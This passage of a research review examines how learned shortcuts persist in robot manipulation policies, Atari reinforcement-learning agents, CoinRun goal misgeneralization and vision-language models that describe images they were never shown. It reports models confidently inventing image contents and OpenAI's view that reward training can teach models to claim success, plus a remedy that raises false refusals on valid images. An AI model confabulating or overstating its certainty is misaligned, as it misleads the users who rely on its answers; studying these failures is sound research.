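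Both models are built on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention follows a moved object. π0's attention no longer did so by the end of its general robot training, before any training on LIBERO.

Attention of this kind shows that the network linked the name to the right part of the picture. It does not show that the link had any effect on the arm. To find that out, Zhang and colleagues blocked the flow of information inside the network. The instruction can affect the movements by two routes:

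- On the grounding pathway, the image patches take in information from the instruction, and the part of the network that generates movements then reads the patches.
- On the direct pathway, the part that generates movements reads the instruction itself, without going through the image.

The experimenters could cut either pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, without changing the images or the instruction. If π0.5 did not use what it had located, cutting the grounding pathway should change nothing. If it did, the arm should reach for the moved object less often. If the direct pathway was sending the arm to the old place, cutting that pathway should make the arm reach for the moved object more often.

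In two of the five tasks, the moved object happened to stand at another object's usual place. An arm might go there by habit, so closing the gripper on the moved object there did not count as a reach. By this strict count, the intact π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials.

| Pathway cut | π0.5: moved object | π0.5: old place | π0: moved object | π0: old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 0 | 197 |
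| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 0 | 126 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 0 | 198 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 2 | 128 |

Each figure counts first closes out of 200. The rest landed elsewhere or, in the two doubtful tasks, on the moved object. π0.5 made 14 of these uncounted closes on the moved object with nothing cut and 40 with the direct pathway cut.

Cutting the grounding pathway reduced the reaches from 29 to 0, so information about the object's new position had been guiding the arm in those trials. Cutting the direct pathway raised the reaches from 29 to 64, reduced closes at the old place by almost half, and raised task successes from 15 to 81. The direct pathway had been steering the arm away from an object that the rest of the network could locate. In a repeat with 250 trials per condition, there were 35 such reaches with nothing cut, 0 without the grounding pathway and 71 without the direct one.

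The results in unchanged scenes are fairly strong evidence that cutting connections did not simply make the policy less predictable. In those scenes, π0.5 still closed on the object in 199 of 200 trials without its direct pathway and in 213 of 250 without its grounding pathway. When everything is in its usual place, either pathway leads to the same spot, which explains why ordinary testing had not revealed the conflict.

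Another manipulation shows more precisely what the direct pathway carries. In the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues gave the direct pathway an instruction for a different object, while the image patches still received the correct one. The hand went to that other object's usual place in 16 of 50 trials. It never went there when the direct pathway received the correct instruction or none.

π0 behaves very differently under the same treatment. With its direct pathway cut, it still closed at the old place in 198 of 200 trials and never on the moved object. There was apparently no usable information about the object's position waiting to take over. Another measurement agrees with this. When the experimenters changed the name in the instruction, the image patches showing the named objects changed more than the rest of the image in π0.5, but less than the rest in π0.

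The two arms make mistakes that look nearly the same, but only π0.5 overrode what it perceived, and it did so in a good share of these trials. To override a perception, a policy must have one that can guide its movement, and only π0.5 passed that test. π0 never linked the object's name to its new position. Lorenz's remark that the shrew disbelieves its senses would be a fair, if colourful, description of π0.5.

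The separation is not perfect. Even without the direct pathway, π0.5 went to the old place in 61 trials, so something in the image or the remaining connections must also lead it there. The instruction tokens have taken in information from the image, so the direct pathway is not purely verbal. All these results come from simulations of a single arm, and Zhang and colleagues cut the pathways in only two of the six models.

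### How far the object moves

In another set of scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a wine bottle and a packet of cream cheese and left their old places empty. Both policies did worse when the target had moved farther. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 percent of those that had moved farther. π0 reached 42.5 percent of those that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none of the rest.

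They propose that the policy retrieves a familiar movement and then corrects it using what the cameras show near the hand. In π0.5, the part of the network that generates movement paid less attention to an object the farther the gripper was from it, and the decline was sharpest for the wrist camera. This would let the arm adjust its grip or correct a small error, but not change its destination. The explanation fits the figures for π0 especially well, because that policy reached some nearby objects even though its attention to their names did not follow them. It is still an interpretation, because nobody has yet manipulated the local correction separately.

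### Repairs

If the information is already in the network, it should be possible to make better use of it without more training. Zhang and colleagues built a repair on this idea, which they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 generates each action chunk by starting from random numbers and changing them in ten small steps until they form a movement. At each step the network calculates a change *v*. The repair also calculates what *v* would have been without each pathway, and takes the differences:

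grounding effect g = v − (v with the grounding pathway cut)

direct effect d = v − (v with the direct pathway cut)

corrected change = v + 5g − d

Subtracting *d* removes the direct pathway's influence, and adding 5*g* strengthens the pull towards the object. The grounding effect comes from a narrower cut than before, which blocks only the flow of information from the object names to the main camera's patches. The weights stay frozen, and the policy is not given the object's location.

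Over 500 trials with swapped groceries, the repair raised reaches to the moved object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. On the unchanged tasks, success fell from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The matched trials are even more convincing, because the repaired policy reached the object in 153 trials where the original had not, and the reverse never happened. The repaired policy needs more computation, about 0.25 seconds per chunk compared with roughly 0.16 for the original.

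The gains were very uneven. The original policy never reached the moved milk in 50 trials, while the repaired one reached it in 46. The repair did not help with the barbecue sauce, where the network's attention to the name also failed to single out the right object. The same method produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 trials with π0. One would expect these results if the repair can only amplify grounding that a model already has.

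An older and more obvious remedy is to strengthen the effect of the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues tried such a method, but it sometimes made matters worse, because strengthening the instruction also strengthens the shortcut it triggers. The robot reached for the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and in most trials it grasped the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

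When objects were swapped, RSS, a retrained version of π0.5, did much better than the repair without training. It reached the swapped objects in 78.8 percent of trials and completed 54.8 percent of the tasks. Averaged over all the suites with moved objects, however, the two had similar success rates, 46.1 and 44.7 percent.

Vo and colleagues corrected their real arm's behaviour by placing a separate vision-language model in front of the policy. This model picked out the objects relevant to the instruction and masked everything else in the camera images. With this filter, the arm correctly refrained in about 95 percent of the trials in which the requested object was absent, presumably because the policy no longer had anything in view to grasp. The filter therefore stops the arm from grabbing whatever is on the table, but the result leaves open whether the policy itself tends to reach for a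 particular place.

### More varied training and newer policies

All of these arms learned from demonstrations with little variety, and there is some evidence that richer data may reduce the problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports an experiment in which π0.5 received extra training on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, that included moved objects, obstacles, shifted cameras and other changes. On tasks that this training had not covered, average success under such changes rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent, a large improvement for so little data.

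Most of the improvement came from learning to get round obstacles, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent. With moved objects it rose only from 61.9 to 68.8 percent. So the policy learned a new manoeuvre from a few varied demonstrations much more readily than it learned to look for the object. The starting figure of 61.9 percent is far above the 16.6 percent that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model with swapped groceries, so the result depends strongly on the particular rearrangement. In a milder test with 1,525 altered layouts, all six of their VLAs closed first on the right object at least 87 percent of the time, so it would be too sweeping to claim that VLAs ignore where things are.

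Newer designs give mixed results. World-action models predict how the scene will change as well as how the arm should move, which might help them respond to the actual scene. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the world-action model LingBot-VA had the best average of 17 policies when conditions changed in the middle of a task, at 81.8 percent. When the changes came before the start, the 2026 VLA MolmoAct2 did best, at 71.2 percent.

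FastWAM, another world-action model from 2026, shows one of the purest scene shortcuts on record. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested it in familiar scenes with instructions that asked for a different object. FastWAM completed the new request in at most 0.5 percent of trials and the original task in at least 95 percent. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which covers about 196,000 simulated trials with outdated, degraded or inconsistent camera images, also found that VLAs and world-action models have different strengths and weaknesses.

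Looking more often does not always help either. A new image is useful only if the policy uses it to choose a destination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* varied how much of each chunk the arm carried out before it looked again, while objects, goals or obstacles shifted during the task. Average success was 21.6 percent when the arm completed the whole chunk, 24.1 percent when it stopped halfway, and 19.2 percent when it stopped after an eighth. Two of the five policies improved with more frequent looking, and one did better looking less often.

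### A robot that cannot count

Some arms persist for the simpler reason that they have no record of what they have already done. In *LTM*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move one, two, three or four objects from a box into a bag and then stop, using 50 demonstrations for each number. The standard π0.5 receives only the current images, so it has no memory of earlier transfers.

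The robot succeeded in 11.25 percent of trials on average. Sun and colleagues noticed that it tended to keep picking objects until about as many were left in the box as had usually been left at the end of the demonstrations. They stopped the tests with three and four objects after ten trials each because the robot went on for so long. Adding a memory that stores a compact code for each change between successive images raised the success rate to 82.5 percent.

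The explanation about the box rests on observation rather than a controlled test, but Sun and colleagues published the count for every trial. The robot without memory moved an average of 2.8 objects when asked for one, 2.6 when asked for two, 4.4 when asked for three and 6.6 when asked for four. If every trial began with the same number of objects in the box, a robot that waited for the familiar ending should have moved the same number each time. Either the starting numbers differed or the instruction had some effect. Starting every trial with a few extra objects in the box would be an easy way to find out.

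Better grounding would not have helped here, because the robot may locate every object correctly and still be unable to tell the second transfer from the fourth. Without memory, a policy also cannot detect that it has just failed twice at the same spot. Lorenz's shrews began to explore after their second fall, but when an arm closes on air and returns to its starting position, its policy receives the same image as before, so it has no new information that would change its action.

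Even the improvement from memory may depend less on counting than it seems. In simulated tasks, Sun and colleagues replaced the contents of the memory with fixed random codes, which gave the policy information about how much time had passed but not about what had happened. Average success was 23.1 percent without memory codes, 44.5 percent with the random ones and 57.7 percent with the real ones, so roughly three-fifths of the benefit came from information about elapsed time. They did not repeat this check on the physical robot, whose good score could partly come from having learned when to stop.

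## Making the game easier: agents trained on video games

Agents that play video games learn from reward, usually the game's score, whereas the robot arms learned by copying people. This makes the agents more like a rat that has practised for food. The games are also software, so a tester can remove an enemy or stop a car without changing the rest of the game. Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs Atari 2600 console games and lets a program play them.

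### A memorised list of button presses

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment originally added none. Each game always started in the same state, and the same button presses always produced the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of presses, without using the picture on the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute records the sequences of presses it has tried and the points that followed. It needs to try each sequence only once, because the result can't vary. It replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random press to look for a better one. In an early comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

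A memorised list of button presses is a purer case of a learned route than anything Lorenz saw. On his account, a shrew running a practised path still needed the right sensations at each step, whereas each press in the list depends only on how many came before it. The policy π(a | o) reduces to π(a | t), where *t* is the number of steps since the game began. Deleting every object from the screen would not change the presses.

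The 2017 paper recommends sticky actions to detect and discourage this. At each step, the game repeats the previous button press with probability ς, normally 0.25, and otherwise carries out the new one. A player who watches the screen can correct for a late press, but a fixed list of presses can't adjust, so every later press may come at the wrong moment. If a list contains ten changes of button, all ten take effect on time in only about 6 percent of attempts (0.75¹⁰).

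The table compares average scores for the Brute and for DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm that plays from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, repeatable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, repeatable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
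| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute learned afresh under sticky actions and could no longer find a list worth replaying, so these figures don't measure how a finished list would fare. An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone comes closer to testing that. They added mild randomness to the games of agents that had memorised their play, and the agents' scores fell sharply. Agents that had trained with some randomness scored lower in the repeatable games but coped better when randomness was added.

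Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, switched them on by default, although they typically lowered scores somewhat. Sticky actions make it hard for an agent to succeed without looking at the screen, but they don't affect which part of the screen it learns to use.

### Editing the game while it runs

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, changed what is on the screen by overwriting the console's memory during play. The games' source code is not public, so they had to work out which memory cells hold each object's position, colour or speed. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten cells to zero turns all the cars black.

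The most instructive change is to Pong, a simple form of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle's height therefore predicts the ball's height, and an agent can play well by watching either. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This makes the game no harder for an agent that watches the ball.

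The Pong agents in this test had learned through PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game can be learned. In earlier work, the same group had also hidden the opponent's paddle, and the agents could no longer catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice, had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were following the ball.

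Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 17 games and 32 changes, most of them simplifications. They compared six deep-learning algorithms: DQN, three later relatives of it (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which used a more complex network. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, and did not learn during the test. The analysis also included 128 people. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15.

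| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
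| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

Because the games score so differently, Blüml and colleagues also calculated a relative change, where *S* is the agent's score and *R* the score from random play:

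performance change = [(S changed − R changed) − (S original − R original)] ÷ |S original − R original|

By this measure, PPO's performance in Pong fell by about 85 percent. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other algorithms generally did worse. People improved in 13 of the 15.

The comparison favours the human players, who always played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning while they played it. Their instructions explained the aim and the scoring, and the sample page for Freeway said that the cars would be stopped. The agents had none of these advantages. They were also fairly small networks, each trained from scratch on one game, so the conclusion in the title should not be extended to the general-purpose models of 2026.

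Simplifying a game did sometimes raise scores. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stayed still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031.

### Persistence or mere failure?

A low score after a change does not show that the agent kept making its old response. It may have stopped doing anything sensible.

Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, is a fairly clear case of failure. PPO fell almost to the level of random play when the paddle and ball were recoloured, even though the game worked the same way. A version of PPO that received plain outlines of the objects instead of the normal image scored 259 before the change and 256 after, so the ordinary agent had probably just stopped recognising the paddle and ball.

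A score of zero in Kangaroo without its monkeys can't show that an old habit persisted, though persistence is a more tempting explanation here. The player is a mother kangaroo who can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or climbing to her joey, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put the punching ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys gone, an agent might go on punching the air where they used to appear, much as the shrews leapt at the missing stone. But when Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the monkey-free game from the start, those agents scored zero too. They had no old habit to persist in and never found another way to earn points. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its barrels. In Seaquest, too, removing the enemies took away the agents' main source of points, so the game was easier only for a player who knew another way to score.

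The results for Freeway are harder to interpret. With the cars stopped, DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN made almost no crossings. Perhaps they had learned to wait for a gap and were still waiting. But when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO's crossings rose from 31 to 39 and MDQN's from 34 to 40, so the lack of movement alone did not stop those two agents from crossing.

Delfosse and colleagues took the agents' lower Ms. Pac-Man scores in a new maze as evidence that the agents follow a remembered pattern. That may well be right, but an agent that was lost would also score poorly. Carr and Watson could tell whether their rats were following a remembered pattern or were lost because they recorded where each rat hit the wall. The equivalent test here would count how often Pac-Man tries to turn at corners that existed only in the old maze. People also did worse in the new maze, so the new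 maze may not be a simplification.

The same kind of follow-up would be useful for Space Invaders. Moving the shields by three pixels, a change that people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475 but PPO's by less than a fifth. DQN may have learned to fire or shelter at exact positions, much as Lorenz's shrews kept to exact paths. Recording where the agent stood after the shields moved would show whether it kept returning to its old positions.

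Pong offers the best evidence of persistence among these games. Two interventions on the opponent's paddle ruined the agents' play, although the ball remained visible and behaved normally. The most likely explanation is that the agents were still steering by the opponent's paddle after it had stopped being useful. Plotting the position of the agent's paddle against the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle would give more direct evidence than the score. The shortcut isn't inevitable, since IMPALA lost only three points.

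Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, have since confirmed the general result in 15 games that they rebuilt from scratch. PPO agents performed worse under most of the changes, including simplifications. The research team overlaps with the earlier ones, so this is not an independent replication. But the new software changes the rules directly, so the earlier drops in performance are unlikely to have come from overwriting a running game's memory. These agents trained without sticky actions, but random pauses at the start of each game and randomness in the rebuilt games would have made a fixed list of actions less useful.

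### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment makes it much easier to tell persistence from failure, because its agents visibly kept their skills. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that differed in layout but always had the coin at the far right. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

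Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

They also proposed a way to tell it apart from a loss of ability. For a given path through the environment, they calculated how likely a goal-seeking agent would be to take it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. They compared this with the path's probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. The figure was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Unlike a score alone, the calculation can distinguish the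 two kinds of failure, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Success rates in CoinRun also need a baseline, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

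Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents were running to the wall or just to the right. Agents reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. So one round of training had produced two different substitutes for the coin, reaching the wall and moving right, and the agent acted on the second, which is simpler.

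The coin was probably never the agents' cue, so it would be misleading to say that their response outlasted its cue. The agents used the screen constantly to clear the obstacles, and the features that set them running to the right were still there after the coin had moved. They were responding to the wrong cue, as the Pong agents and some of the robot arms did. A memorised list of presses, by contrast, continues without any cue from the screen. Moving the coin distinguished these two cases only because the agents went somewhere specific and got there competently.

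### How much variety is enough?

The agents kept following the wrong cue because doing so never reduced their reward in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents ignored it much less often, and more variation reduced the problem further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and the trained agents could then find it anywhere.

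The 2 percent figure has not held up as a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a mouse could learn the wrong goal, such as going to a corner because the cheese was usually there. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the games until the right and wrong goals called for different behavior in about 10 percent of the levels, while in the third game 1 percent was enough.

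Their explanation is that training can stop slightly short of the best result. Suppose the best possible average reward is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of a hundred. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best result may produce that mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried to give the rare levels more weight, using training methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent currently gets there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on the levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on those levels more often. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best of them worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down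 to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. With an estimate instead, the same method did worse than standard training in the most complex game. If no level separates the two goals, a method cannot favour such levels unless it can also create new ones.

*CoinRun* reports a different fix. An agent kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information, and it turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

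It is still hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that 12 maze agents, each trained with a single goal object, generally followed shape more than colour.

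Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents a second time, usually with a different object as the goal, which produced another 96 agents. Afterwards the copies still favoured features of the first object, even when the second shared none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. Agents can thus keep favouring an earlier cue through a second round of successful training. But the first object appeared in the second stage only when it was the goal again, so the agents had no chance to learn that going to it no longer brought a reward.

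## Leaving out the picture or the premise: language models

Most leading chatbots now run on models that take images as well as text. The simplest removal test for such a model is to ask about a picture without attaching one. Users also do this by accident when an upload fails. The model should point out that there is no picture.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of 200 questions of this kind, called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions as plain text to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time.

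The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The models keep describing a picture, but what they describe varies, so this is not a stereotyped response in the strict sense, as a verbal tic left behind by a reward would be.

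Phantom-0 also removes only part of the cue. A question about "this chest X-ray" still implies that there is an X-ray, much as the run along the glass may still have prompted the shrews to jump.

### The wording around the question

Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an added instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The figure of just over 60 percent comes from the test without this instruction.

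Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. The companies' own chat apps normally detected a missing picture more often than the bare models did, but this line removed most of that advantage. The line is false, though, so a model that then describes a picture is partly repeating the user's mistake.

*Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI's explanation is that models trained to earn a high reward may learn to claim success, or to sound sure of an uncertain answer.

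Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, and the two results don't necessarily conflict. The questions and instructions differed, and OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But a developer that reduces the rate to 9 percent on one set of questions can't assume it will be low on another.

### Asking whether the picture is there

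A model that describes a missing picture may be unable to detect that the picture is missing, or it may be able to detect this but answer anyway. One way to find out is to ask the model whether a picture is present.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 14 models and ten sets of questions. They presented each question with the right image, with a wrong image from the same field, with one from another field, and with a black image. In one condition, the model only answered the question. In the other, it also had to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and its answer counted only if it chose "related".

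Miah and colleagues report mirages as a share of all trials, including those with the right image. The table converts their figures to a share of the trials with a wrong or black image.

| Model | Simply answering | Classifying the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 81% |
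| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% |

The three strongest models in the table could usually tell that the image was unsuitable, but they usually answered anyway when nobody asked whether it was suitable. They resemble the robot policy π0.5, which often overrode what it perceived. BLIP2 is more like π0, which had no such perception to override.

Part of the drop comes from a change in scoring. In the first condition, a grader looked only for signs of uncertainty, so an accurate description of the wrong image could count as a mirage. The scoring change is unlikely to explain drops of 60 points or more.

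The direct question also needs a control with the right image. Another model, Phi-3.5-Vision, had a low mirage rate when it had to classify, but only because it labelled nearly everything as unrelated.

A correct classification only partly answers Lorenz's question. It shows that the network can detect an unsuitable image when asked, but the network may not have done so while answering the original question about the image.

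Telling a model that a picture is missing should make little difference if its description of the picture was simply its best guess. Asadi and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell on all three sets of questions. On one, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that the model works in two modes and picks up more hidden clues when it proceeds as if it had an image. That is plausible, but the added instruction also asked for reasons, and they did not test a neutral instruction of similar length.

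In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models while the image was present. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in much the same words without the image. A classifier that compared matched pairs of answers was right 97 and 96 percent of the time on a set of radiology questions, but only 71 and 76 percent on a set with more informative wording.

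Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models sometimes form a false image internally and sometimes answer from the words alone. The evidence for this distinction is weak. A model can have legitimate reasons to give the same answer with and without an image, and nobody altered the model's internal activity to see whether the answer changed, as Zhang and colleagues did with the robot arms.

### How much the question gives away

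Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six standard sets of image and video questions without showing them the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy.

Those percentages include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5 percent of the time with images and 43.9 percent without them, so it kept 67 percent of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 20 percent. Measured from that baseline, the persistence ratio is (43.9 − 20) ÷ (65.5 − 20), or about 0.52. Even this ratio depends on the questions as much as on the model. The instructions stated that there was an image and required an answer, so the model had little opportunity to say that the image was missing.

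The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models, which could see the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Similarly, the scene may have indicated the correct action to the robot arms that ignored nonsense instructions.

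### Why training permits it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) argues that mirages result from how developers train these models. In this view, a mirage is a reasonable guess that training never discouraged.

Their argument starts from the usual training objective, which has the same form as the one for the robot arms. For an image *V*, a question *Q* and the correct answer *A*, the penalty is −log p(A | Q, V), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

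The best possible model that uses the image has an average penalty of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a penalty of H(A | Q), the uncertainty given the question alone. The difference is the information that the image adds:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Suppose an image always shows the answer to a yes-or-no question. If half of the answers are yes, the image adds one bit of information. If 90 percent are yes, it adds only about 0.47 bits, so a model that ignores the image loses less than half as much information. As that loss approaches zero, training does almost nothing to favor a model that uses the image.

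If every training question comes with a proper image, the objective contains no term for a blank or missing one, so the model's response in that case doesn't affect its training score.

Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training has made likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image *v*, given the question *q*. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the model will answer roughly as if it had received an image of that kind. Statisticians call this imputation, replacing a missing value with a likely one.

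Imputation would also explain a bias that Asadi and colleagues found. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without giving it any images. "Normal" was among its most common answers, but it named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. Images often enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image to accompany a medical question may be one that shows a disease.

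Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. The formula for the difference is a theorem, and an objective plainly can't penalise behaviour on inputs it never includes. But imputation is an assumption. A model could instead decline to answer when an image is missing, without lowering its training score. The claim that training data never include such cases is also too broad, because the public dataset VizWiz contains visual questions that can't be answered.

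Ahmed and colleagues asked five models 4,751 questions without the images to see how often they could answer correctly from the wording alone. At least one model answered correctly on 2,190 questions (46.1%). The researchers note that chance explains much of this. At least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, the figure was 17.5%.

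The value of the image also varied by benchmark. Including it raised accuracy by 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM and by 77 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. Ignoring the image is therefore nearly optimal for some kinds of question but greatly lowers accuracy on others.

If the argument is right, models should answer without seeing the image more often where the image adds less. Across the ten sets of questions they did, with a correlation of −0.87. But the correlation almost disappeared when multiple-choice and open-ended questions were considered separately. Perhaps the models were just more willing to answer when the question offered a list of options.

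### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called TIDE. The first stage trains the model to match each question with the right image out of five candidates. The second shows it each of 3,000 questions four times, once each with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model should give the usual answer when the image is right and otherwise say that it can't answer from this image.

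They applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs, using some models more than once. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45 to 88 percent of the black and wrong images, and afterwards on 3 to 18 percent. In a test built from a different collection of questions, one model's rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, with almost no change in accuracy. All these rates are probably too high, because the automatic grader found more mirages than human graders did in a sample of the same answers.

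In four runs with one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate on black images fell from 73.9 to 0.4 percent. On wrong images from the same field, it fell only from 37.5 to 24.4 percent. The model has to compare the details of a chest X-ray with the question to notice that it is the wrong one.

The trained models also sometimes refuse to answer when the image is fine. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these false refusals rose from 2.6 to 14.8 percent on average. In the worst run, which used a different model, they reached 44.3 percent and accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

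The control experiments are better evidence about the cause than the main result is. In these experiments, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, using only the second stage.

| Additional training | Mirages on black and wrong images | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
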